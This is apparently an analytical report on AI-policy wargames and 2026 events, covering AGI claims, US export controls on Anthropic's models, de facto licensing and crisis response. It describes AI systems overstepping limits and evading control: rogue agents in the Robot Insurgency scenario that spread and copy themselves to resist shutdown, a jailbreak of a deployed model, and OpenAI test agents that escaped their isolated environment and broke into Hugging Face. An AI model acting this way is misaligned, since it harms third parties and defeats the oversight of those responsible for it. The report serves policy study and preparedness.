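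In the example, even the player who fears a permanent Chinese lead does better to wait for the government's tests if little is lost by waiting. Supporting the company at once has an expected loss of about 0.51 units, because there is a 51% chance of wasting one unit on a false claim. Testing first has an expected loss of about 0.25 units from the chance that the tests give the wrong answer, plus whatever is lost through delay if the claim is true. Testing first is still better unless the player would lose more than about 0.6 units from the delay alone, which is 15% of what this player thinks being first is worth. Two weeks of tests might lose the player far less than that if AGI is a better office worker, but far more if it is already designing its successor.

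A government could shorten the wait by preparing the tests beforehand. Girven lists the ability to act quickly as a separate theme of the six runs, but the two needs overlap, since an official who already has the tests and the examiners has less reason to bypass normal procedure.

### Fear of China and fear of the AI

Some disagreements were about priorities, which better tests would not have settled. Some players worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China. They tended to recommend holding back China's progress or speeding up America's, and their options ranged from supporting the company to sabotaging its rival. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for a working understanding with China, for the sake of long-term human security.

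The two groups could agree that the claim was true, that AGI was enormously powerful and that time was short. Those who mainly fear China would see each of these as a reason to hurry, while those who mainly fear the AI would see each as a reason to slow down, because a more powerful system does more damage if its makers lose control of it. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether the company can control what it has built, and partly about which disaster a government should be more willing to risk.

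No team played China, so the exercise could not show whether Beijing would accept an entente or how it would react to a faster American programme. Predd and colleagues describe tendencies in what players said. There were only six groups, so a different mix of players could have changed the balance between the two fears.

### Why governments act late in Intelligence Rising

The players in Two Moonshots encounter AGI when it is nearly finished or, if the company's claim is true, already built. Intelligence Rising covers roughly the decade before that point, when a government could still prepare, but its facilitators found that the state teams usually responded late, with policies aimed at the previous generation of AI.

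The order of play causes part of the delay. Suppose a company completes a new language system in turn one, and the facilitator announces that its products are putting people out of work. In turn two the government uses a policy action to retrain those workers. But all teams move at once, so the company is also rolling dice for its next system. If the roll succeeds, the retraining scheme and the more capable system arrive together. The government could have acted on the next system in advance, but only by using one of its two actions on a problem that did not exist yet.

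The facilitators also saw state teams act on AI early in the game and then fail to follow up as other problems competed for their time. A government gets two policy actions a turn, so it has taken at most eight by the end of turn four, about eight years into the story. If it uses two of them on an early agreement with its rival and the other six on unemployment, cyberattacks and elections abroad, it has none left for checking that the rival is keeping the agreement. Real governments can do more than one thing a year, but a president's time is limited in much the same way.

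Elections also interrupt strategy. An American presidential election occurs every second turn, so a game of five to seven turns contains between two and four, and any plan that needs two turns in a row will span an election. The same players continue, but the administration they represent may change. When a populist won the presidency in one online game, the American team kept its old aims but found them much harder to carry out. The Chinese team faces no comparable vote, but a long agreement can look riskier to China because the United States may not want it in four years' time.

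That election also resulted from the American team breaking its agreement, and another facilitator might have let the government survive. A team's strategy therefore depends partly on how the facilitator thinks voters would react.

The facilitators illustrate the combined effect with the global stability score, which might fall from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by turn four. These figures are not an average of recorded scores.

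The rules tend to lower the stability score. Companies pull ahead by default, their products create new concerns, and each government can respond to at most two things a turn. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that every turn brings two new concerns, and each one lowers the score by a point if no government deals with it. If the American and Chinese teams together deal with one concern a turn, the score falls from 7 to 3 by the end of turn four, even if nobody starts a war or releases an unsafe system.

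The players' choices still matter in this example. If each government used one of its two actions on a concern every turn, the score would stay at 7. Governments tend not to, because they also want to win, and doing so would leave only half their actions for their own goals. The score therefore falls because of both the rules and how people play under them, and the published games provide no way to measure the two effects separately. To do that, the organisers would have to run some games in which governments had more actions, or in which companies did not start with an advantage, and compare the scores.

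RAND's economic games provide some evidence from outside these rules. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven, Smith and Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 of them, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. Its main conclusion is that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and that the losses could overwhelm existing safety nets.

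These players also expected the government to be overtaken, even though they were not limited to two actions and had no scores to protect. RAND had written the economic disruption into the scenarios, so the games cannot show how likely it is. However, the players had relevant experience, and they judged that existing programmes would not cope.

### Preparing before anyone makes the claim

The Canadian exercise was about what governments should do in advance. CIGI and the Privy Council Office brought together about 30 people in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Unlike RAND's players, they received a background paper beforehand. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

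The organisers began with five paths that AI might take by 2030, from a stall at today's level to systems more capable than all of humanity combined. They also varied how reliably people could control the systems, how many developers were at the frontier, and how far apart those developers were. From these they built five scenarios, three of which involve artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main dangers | Suggested response |
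|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI; users mostly in control | Economic upheaval; people gradually losing their place in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | War fought or set off by AI | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
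| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make the ASI serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs that nobody can control | Human extinction or loss of power | International cooperation to prevent anyone from building such a system |

CIGI concluded that governments must start preparing now for the whole range of possibilities, including that a company or a state develops AGI or ASI within five years. It accepts that people can reasonably doubt this timetable, but argues that remaining unprepared would be imprudent given the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the stated views of credible scientists. It adds that there could be as little as one or two years left.

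The workshop is better evidence of what officials and experts thought worth planning for than of what will happen. CIGI chose scenarios to bring out neglected dangers, and three of the five involved superintelligence, so a recommendation to prepare for it was always likely. The published conclusions also draw on background literature, and CIGI says they do not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

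The scenarios help explain the split in Two Moonshots. Players who feared China were mostly trying to avoid a Hyperpower scenario with Beijing in charge, and players who feared the AI were trying to avoid Rogue ASI. A company that says it has built AGI is describing what its system can do, but whether Hypercompetition, Hyperpower or Rogue ASI follows depends on who else is close behind and whether anyone can control the result. Testing only the system's abilities would therefore not give either group all the information it needed.

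CIGI's most demanding recommendation is that governments should prevent anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate and qualified process has found the risk to the world tolerable. Scientists from many countries would define the capability levels above which a developer needed permission before starting work. Scientists and other experts would estimate a proposed system's benefits and risks, and political institutions would separately decide how much risk to accept, ideally after consulting the public. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, one committee has to make both judgements within a two-hour session, after the company says it has already built the system.

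The arrangement would work only if every government with authority over a leading AI company took part. CIGI recommends that the United States and China develop its building blocks alongside their national programmes. If they are unwilling, it recommends that other governments begin work on agreements that the two could join later. A country like Canada cannot order an American or Chinese developer to hand over a system for testing, so the arrangement may also be its most practical way to learn whether a foreign company's claim is true.

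## Supporting, partnering with or taking over the company

A government that believes a company's claim still has to decide how closely to tie itself to that company. In Two Moonshots, the company opens the discussion by asking for help. In Intelligence Rising, either side can approach the other first, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe state teams whose actions ranged from small favours to nationalisation.

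### From favours to ownership

A favour, such as a tax break or a quick permit for a power station, leaves the company free to do as it likes. Procurement gives the government more influence, because a large customer can set conditions on what it buys, though not on what the company sells to others. In a public-private partnership, the government might supply computing power, security and secret data, while the company supplies researchers and access to its systems. A majority stake lets the government choose the company's board, and nationalisation gives it full ownership.

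For a government worried about AGI, knowing what the company has built and having the power to stop its release matter more than the legal form of the arrangement. Doing the company favours provides neither this knowledge nor this power. A partnership usually provides some of the knowledge, but the government gets a say over release only if the two sides have agreed to that.

In Intelligence Rising, Chinese teams tend to merge state and company early. American teams usually partner with companies late, and even then they often leave the company in charge of deployment. An American president may therefore pay for a system and protect it from spies but be unable to delay its release.

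Merging does little to speed up research. At the end of the illustrative turn described earlier, each company had four units of talent and each government had one. If the Chinese teams pooled their talent, they would roll five dice and have a 60% chance of a breakthrough, compared with 52% for the American company on its own. The Americans could get the same extra die through a partnership.

China gains more from acting as one side. In that example, the Chinese company secretly broke an inspection agreement that its own government had just accepted. After a merger, China could still cheat, but only if its leaders chose to. They could also slow a project down without having to find out about it first.

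American players rarely use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other business. A government might use it to claim part of a data centre's computing capacity without buying the company that owns it. Players may neglect it partly because their policy actions are so limited, and partly because many don't know the law, whereas a real White House has lawyers who would suggest it.

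### Extra checks on American nationalisation

When an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator imposes extra checks. There is good reason to expect resistance in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War. But the checks affect what the games can show about American behaviour.

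Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover succeeds on a roll of three or higher, a 67% chance. The Chinese team rolls once. The American team has to succeed on three such rolls, one each for Congress, the courts and whether the best researchers stay. Its chance is about 30%, so it would need more than three attempts on average. In a game of five to seven turns, an American player who wanted to nationalise the company might sensibly settle for a partnership.

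The facilitator's rulings therefore partly explain why American nationalisation was rare and why the US differed from China. The rulings may well be realistic, but any realism comes from what the designers already believed about the two countries. The same plan could also have fared better or worse under a different facilitator.

The checks do not explain why American partnerships come so late. They do not prevent a partnership in the first turn, and a government that expects to fail at nationalisation has more reason to try something else early. The delay more likely has the same causes as the state teams' other late responses. The company keeps control over deployment partly because players choose to leave it there, and partly because a company that knows its government will struggle to take it over can negotiate better terms.

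### What companies hide and what they trade

Companies in Intelligence Rising can keep research secret from their own governments, and some teams do. A company that announces a breakthrough attracts regulators, spies and perhaps a takeover attempt, so it has a strong reason to hide one. To investigate, its government must use a policy action that it also needs for other things. Even in a partnership, a company can share one project and continue another in private. The hidden project may be the more dangerous one, because companies in the game also tend to neglect safety.

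Companies can keep secrets more easily in the game than in reality, because no employee resigns in protest or talks to a journalist. A real company training a very large model would also need enough chips and electricity that its suppliers would notice. A government could use those signs to detect the training, but not to learn what the system could do.

Companies and states also bargain over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to. The government wants the weapons, and the company has the AI and the people needed to build them. The company might offer its help in exchange for money or lighter regulation, or refuse in order to keep its technology out of war. A government that depends on the company for weapons will find it harder to threaten the company over anything else.

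### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took control of a company's deployment decision without buying any part of the company. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June that set up a classified process for testing advanced models. The order also called for a framework under which companies would voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models. It did not require licenses, and Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so without an existing or new statute.

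Ten days later, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was the version with powerful hacking abilities, and Fable was the one with safeguards for public use. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

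Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

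The rules fit this purpose badly. A model's weights are plainly technology, but customers receive only the model's answers, because it runs on the company's servers. A control on the weights alone would therefore mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers who could have fixed the fault. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

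The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

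An agreed test might have settled much of this argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting without a formal testing process or a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not done the preparatory work or hired the necessary experts, PYMNTS reported. The Two Moonshots players had wanted the government to build this kind of expertise.

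Without a test, it was also hard to tell whether the government was acting out of concern for safety or because of a grudge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism.

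The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Customers in other countries had lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* suggested that American allies might see the episode as a warning about depending on the United States.

### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term norm. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now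 dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen early users themselves, through programmes that gave partners access for cyber defence.

This amounts to licensing if a company can't safely refuse. The June order made cooperation voluntary, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A company that knows the Commerce Department can cut off its customers by letter has good reason to comply even when cooperation is voluntary.

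Critics with very different politics concluded that the framework was in practice a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called it voluntary in name only. The conservative AEI wrote of an "ad hoc licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect required approval from the start. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the label is just a partisan complaint, though they were all interpreting the same few events.

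The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. By October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether companies that joined could also share their models with foreign governments. An ordinary licensing law would answer these questions in public and let a company appeal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described the uncertainty these case-by-case interventions created for the industry.

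In Intelligence Rising, American governments often partner with the company and leave deployment to it. In June 2026 the US government did nearly the opposite, taking control of deployment without a partnership or a stake in the company. No published account of Intelligence Rising or the RAND exercises seems to describe players using export controls to withdraw an American company's model. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted ways to shut down particular systems, but they meant infected machines and expected the companies to cooperate. Shenk and colleagues found that players in Viral Uplift generally doubted that anyone could contain advanced AI capabilities, and that they prioritised medical defences, detection and public-private partnerships.

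The main games would also have trouble representing such an episode. A team in Intelligence Rising could attempt it, since a policy action can be almost anything. But the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and a turn lasts two years, so the facilitator would cover the order, the dispute and the reversal in one ruling. In RAND's format, a committee could recommend the order but would never see the company respond by withdrawing the models from everybody, which turned a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown. To prepare officials for this decision, a game would need somebody to play the company and turns that last days.

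### What business could do itself

Even a government that controlled the leading AI company would not control how thousands of other businesses used its products. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (Society Speaks, 2026) describes RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, in which players act as business and civil society leaders facing problems caused by AI. The warnings about job losses described earlier came from 26 games, analysed by Sytsma and colleagues, that combined this scenario with another called Economic Crisis. Players considered what the country would need if public trust in institutions, the economy and technical control of AI were all at risk of failing.

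*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a companion study, sets out what organisations outside government could do about this under existing law. It draws on five RAND exercises, published research and interviews with people in business and civil society. It proposes that leading developers have a separate team responsible for AI risk, a formal route for passing warnings upwards, and a written safety case (an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). A smaller firm could start by naming a responsible executive, listing where it uses AI, and making sure a person can override the system when a decision has serious consequences.

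Customers, investors and insurers could pressure developers by making safety a condition of contracts, investments or insurance policies. Employers, unions and charities could plan for retraining, and community organisations could help people cope with shocks and give them reliable information. The study combines three kinds of evidence, so it is hard to say how many of these ideas came from the games.

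The dispute over Fable offers some support for giving business partners a larger role. If the reports are right, Amazon, an investor and supplier, found the weakness before any government test did. But Amazon had no agreed procedure for deciding how serious the weakness was, and the matter ended with an export order. Private checks also depend on what a developer is willing to reveal. A company that hides a project from its own government, as some do in Intelligence Rising, would probably hide it from its insurer too.

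### Companies rehearse for a public revolt

AI companies have begun to run exercises of their own. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what the public and politicians might do after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

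The planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground in the November elections and, after a disaster, move quickly to shut AI down. They expected a shutdown to be difficult. Many members of Congress know little about AI, and the economy has come to depend on investment in data centres. People can also already download many capable models, and an order to an American company would not remove those copies. Some Democrats had proposed pausing advanced AI or banning superintelligence. A proposal to require an off switch on advanced systems had support from both parties and parts of the industry, although experts doubted that anyone could switch off every AI system.

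The companies are preparing for what officials will do to them after a crisis like the ones RAND's players practise responding to, and much of their effort goes into educating members of Congress. Executives knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the measures politicians would turn to after a disaster. If the government has no plan of its own by then, it may have to start from one the companies helped write.

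The companies' planners also expected a more hostile government than those in most of these games. Two Moonshots players discussed how to help the American company, and American teams in Intelligence Rising look for a partnership. In both cases, a rival's progress gives the government a reason to want the company to succeed. After a domestic attack that cut off power and water, the government would instead have a strong reason to restrain the company, particularly if investigators traced the attack to one of its models.

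## Finding the source of an attack and containing the damage

Before a government can restrain the company responsible for an AI disaster, it must know whether a company was responsible and, if so, which one. Players in Robot Insurgency, the RAND scenario that opens with 26 deaths in Los Angeles, lack this information for half of the session. In the first turn, the President's advisers must respond to a cyberattack that American intelligence agencies cannot explain. Their options include military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

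Participants learn only in the second turn that the culprits are uncontrolled AI agents, which are still spreading. But rogue agents are already among the suspects in the first turn, when one purpose of the shutdown is to contain them. A real committee might take longer to suspect them, so the scenario may make attribution (establishing who or what caused an attack) look easier than it would be.

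### Why the response depends on the attacker

Players in all four runs argued about the most likely attacker, and what they wanted to do depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A member the United States would want |
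| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | A partner the United States would need at once |

Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking Beijing for close cooperation against an AI.

Either mistake would be hard to undo. If the committee sends forces towards Taiwan and the attacker turns out to be a rogue AI, the committee will have threatened the government whose help it needs to clear the agents out of Chinese networks. If it shares details of its damaged systems with Beijing and Beijing was behind the attack, it will have told the attacker what worked. The first briefing includes reports of similar attacks worldwide, which make it somewhat less likely that a single hostile state is responsible. But a state could attack other countries, or some of its own systems, to avoid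 suspicion.

A committee that knows very little has good reason to wait for proof, but it is also strongly tempted to act. All four groups wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and players said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive.

Players also worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis even if it had not caused it, and they asked for ways to deter this. Such measures could be hard to distinguish from retaliation. A fleet sent to deter China looks much like one sent to punish it, and China might respond the same way to either.

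Knowing that an AI agent carried out an attack would not show who owned the agent or whether the owner intended the attack, and players wanted to be able to find out both. If a Chinese company accidentally lost control of its agents, an attack by them would hardly be an act of war, since nobody in China would have ordered it, and the company might know better than anyone how to stop it.

Players emphasised attribution partly because they were asked in the first turn to consider who was responsible. They themselves judged that the main responses were mutually exclusive, and that judgement does not seem to depend on the makeup of the group. Eleven of the 17 current and former officials were in the fourth group, which had no analysts, while the third group had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

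In other exercises, players already know who the opponent is. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which members of two House committees played in July 2026, Beijing was the opponent in a crisis over Taiwan. Knowing this helps players practice dealing with China, but it prepares them less well for the first days after an attack that nobody has claimed.

### What to do before the answer arrives

Because attribution might take days, players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They called for stronger cyber defences around critical infrastructure and the military's command and communications systems. They also proposed isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

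Smith and colleagues describe these as "no-regret" options, meaning that the committee would not regret them whoever the attacker turned out to be. It might still regret their side effects. Cutting a data centre off from the network could interrupt a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and perhaps nobody would know in advance which services would fail. Players recognised that their emergency measures would have large social and economic effects, and they asked for estimates of those effects, which the government does not have ready.

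Players also did not know where to begin. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure so that they could take it offline before the attacker reached it. Without one, they fell back on the sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical. Those sectors are a starting point, but they are too broad to identify, for example, which water pumping stations share the same weak control software.

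Agencies could prepare such a list, and estimate what would happen if a given data centre went offline, as routine work before a crisis. During a crisis, both tasks would take time from the specialists trying to identify the attacker.

### Switching off the machines

The groups had doubts about a general shutdown, so they looked for ways to stop only the most dangerous machines. Officials would first need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems are in use in the United States and which share the weakness the attacker exploited. They would then need somebody who could turn those machines off, usually the company that made or operates them. Many of the robots might be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad, possibly in a country under suspicion.

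An instruction to switch off might also fail if it reaches a robot through software the attacker controls, because the attacker can make the robot ignore it. Some players therefore wanted physical switches inside the machines. Others asked for manual backups, so that staff could run a water plant by hand while its control system was down.

In two of the runs, players also considered what it would take to install shutdown switches before a crisis. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether the government could work with all the companies that now put networked parts in their products. A hacker could try to operate any switch that officials can operate remotely, and one who succeeded could stop every ambulance of a certain make. A government could also misuse the switches, for example by stopping people's cars on the day of a protest.

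A switch that somebody has to press on the machine itself avoids most of these dangers but is far slower when thousands of machines are involved. The groups did not settle on a mechanism and were unsure how the government should coordinate a shutdown with private companies.

### Fighting agents that do not answer

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none knew how best to do it. Suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

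Vermeer (2025), a RAND colleague who had worked on the scenario, then examined the most extreme options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* covers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool" AI that defenders would release against the rogue system. One country could in principle carry out any of these alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people tend to propose such options as if they were workable. The article explains that people consider them because today's models already run across several data centres, and a rogue AI trying to survive would copy itself to any server it could reach, so stopping it might mean taking down large parts of the internet.

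The remedy would then cause much of the damage the attacker intended. The players' second-turn plans relied on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society, which requires working networks. One group pointed out that the agents had probably already compromised the telephone and internet systems, and asked for separate communications that officials could trust. All the groups wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, because they thought the existing ones might be impossible to restore.

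A similar conflict arose over AI itself. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing defensive systems during an attack. But isolating suspect data centres could take away the computing power needed for that work. A government that wanted to do both would have to decide beforehand which data centres to protect and keep running.

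Players also struggled to judge the goals of the agents, which never communicate in the scenario. Players therefore asked for a better understanding of an AI's possible motives and for the ability to capture copies of it for study. Without some idea of its goals, a committee cannot tell whether the AI would bargain, or whether attacking one of its data centres would make it more dangerous. Players also wanted rules of engagement for such an opponent, and every group thought cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital.

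Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. This pessimism comes largely from the script, in which the agents spread just as far whether a committee isolated data centres in the first turn or did nothing. The exercise therefore cannot show whether early containment would work. Smith and colleagues have suggested later runs in which players have rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure, or start from a written playbook and criticise it. Comparing those runs with the first four could suggest which preparations change players' decisions. Showing that they change the outcome would require a game in which the agents' spread depends on what players do.

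### What to ask of the public

Two of the four groups discussed how the public would react. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their response. After learning about the rogue agents, they asked what people might do to protect themselves, and disagreed about what the government should encourage.

Some players thought the threat was large enough to call for something like wartime civil defence, in which civilians might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could worsen the damage by wrecking systems the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group of players reached a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need effective messages whichever policy it chose.

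How much the public can help depends largely on whether people can recognise an infected machine. If the government can identify one model of delivery robot as unsafe and explain how to remove its battery, the public could disable the robots faster than any official shutdown would. If it can only warn that some robots may be dangerous, people will probably destroy many harmless ones, along with evidence that investigators need. Only two groups discussed the subject, and neither agreed on an answer, so these runs are more useful for identifying the problem than for recommending a policy.

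### When a series of attacks becomes a national crisis

In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues told senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France that criminals were using FlowGPT, the fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew roughly who was attacking and with what, but they had to decide whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or an unusually bad version of a problem that cyber agencies handle every day.

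Participants had neither agreed triggers nor a single event comparable to the deaths in Los Angeles to settle what they were facing, so they spent time debating it when they could have been responding. They wanted governments to agree in advance on escalation thresholds, the points at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. A threshold might, for example, give the cyber agency emergency powers and require the cabinet to meet as soon as attacks have interrupted two essential services for more than a day.

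A threshold would also make it harder to put off an embarrassing decision. Because the state had backed FlowGPT's developer, acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and harming an asset the government considered strategic. Ministers in that position have a strong reason to keep calling the attacks routine. If they had agreed to a threshold before the crisis, they would at least have to explain why they were ignoring it.

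The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it can be set in the wrong place. Criminals who know the threshold can stay just below it, and thousands of small frauds may do more harm than one power cut without ever crossing it. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) calls for a broader framework for government decisions, to be in place before attackers make full use of AI. A government could combine the two approaches by using thresholds to decide when ministers must meet and letting the ministers decide what to do.

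The cabinets also lacked information. National agencies had never assessed how vulnerable essential services and the government's own computers were to attackers using AI, so the cabinets could not decide what to protect first. The American players had the same problem. The cabinets also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, and relied on a voluntary account from its developer, which had reason to understate the risks. Public money gave these governments an advantage, because they could make funding and contracts depend on the company sharing information, but they would have needed to write those conditions before the crisis.

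The Europeans came closer than the Robot Insurgency groups to working out how a government should communicate with the public. They found specific, practical information for the people and organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. This advice is easier to follow in their scenario, where a government can tell hospitals how to protect a particular system, than in one where nobody knows which machines are safe.

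Participants disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence (information about the attackers and their methods) only with a small network of trusted allies or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Restricting it protects intelligence sources and means fewer people learn of an attack method they could copy. But criminals can attack through poorly defended computers in any country, so withholding a warning from a rival may leave its computers open for use in the next attack. Participants also found negotiating during the crisis too slow and wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

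In the second turn, a competitor released a model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. This removed most of the options the cabinets had in the first turn, because a government can press a developer to limit who uses its service but has no similar control over copies people already have. Participants turned to monitoring misuse and hardening critical systems, including by simulating attacks on them. They also saw that the crisis was bringing in money and political attention, which a government could use to make lasting preparations.

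### Restricting models or pursuing people

Players in Viral Uplift, RAND's scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, faced the same question about access to AI, with higher stakes. Across the ten exercises, Shenk and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people and states most likely to misuse them.

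Restrictions on models cover even people unknown to intelligence agencies. They might also have prevented the accident that begins the scenario, since a careless laboratory may not be on any list of threats. But they slow down legitimate biologists and do little once a capable model is available to download. Players' advice also centered on this tension between security and scientific and commercial progress.

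Pursuing dangerous actors leaves research largely alone and uses methods that intelligence agencies already have. It works best if few people are able and willing to make a biological weapon, so the choice is related to the players' other disagreement, over whether AI multiplies existing biological threats or changes them altogether. If AI mainly helps groups that already have laboratories and expertise, agencies can watch those groups. But if it enables many more people to make such a weapon, agencies will miss some of those people, and limits on the models become more valuable.

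Players' recommendations also depended on their thresholds for escalation and deterrence, such as how far a state could go towards an AI-designed weapon before the United States responded. A threat to retaliate does little to deter a state that expects it could release a virus without being traced. As in Robot Insurgency, a government may also have to distinguish an accident from an attack while the harm is still spreading.

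Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the no-regret options in Robot Insurgency, early detection is useful whoever made the virus and whether or not they meant to release it. It also helps against natural viruses, so funding it is easier to justify before people agree on how dangerous AI is.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody died, and the damage was much smaller than in any of RAND's scenarios. But for several days Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had attacked it without knowing whose they were. The committee in Robot Insurgency is in a similar position.

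The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. They escaped from their isolated environment. Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected activity by agents in a cybersecurity test; they let the test continue | OpenAI knows that its agents are misusing an internal system |
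| 5 July | OpenAI finds that the internal system has a serious security breach and takes it offline; tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI's senior responders do not grasp how far the agents are communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Neither company has connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public learns that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose |
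| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data | Still no known link to OpenAI |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity by its agents | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the intrusion | The public learns whose agents they were |

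Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attacker might have used a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions. In fact, most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had never released. A committee working from those two possibilities would probably have looked for a human hacker. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent system was responsible.

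The companies found the source of the attack by combining evidence that each held separately. OpenAI found login details for Hugging Face among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim, but the combined evidence pointed to OpenAI's agents.

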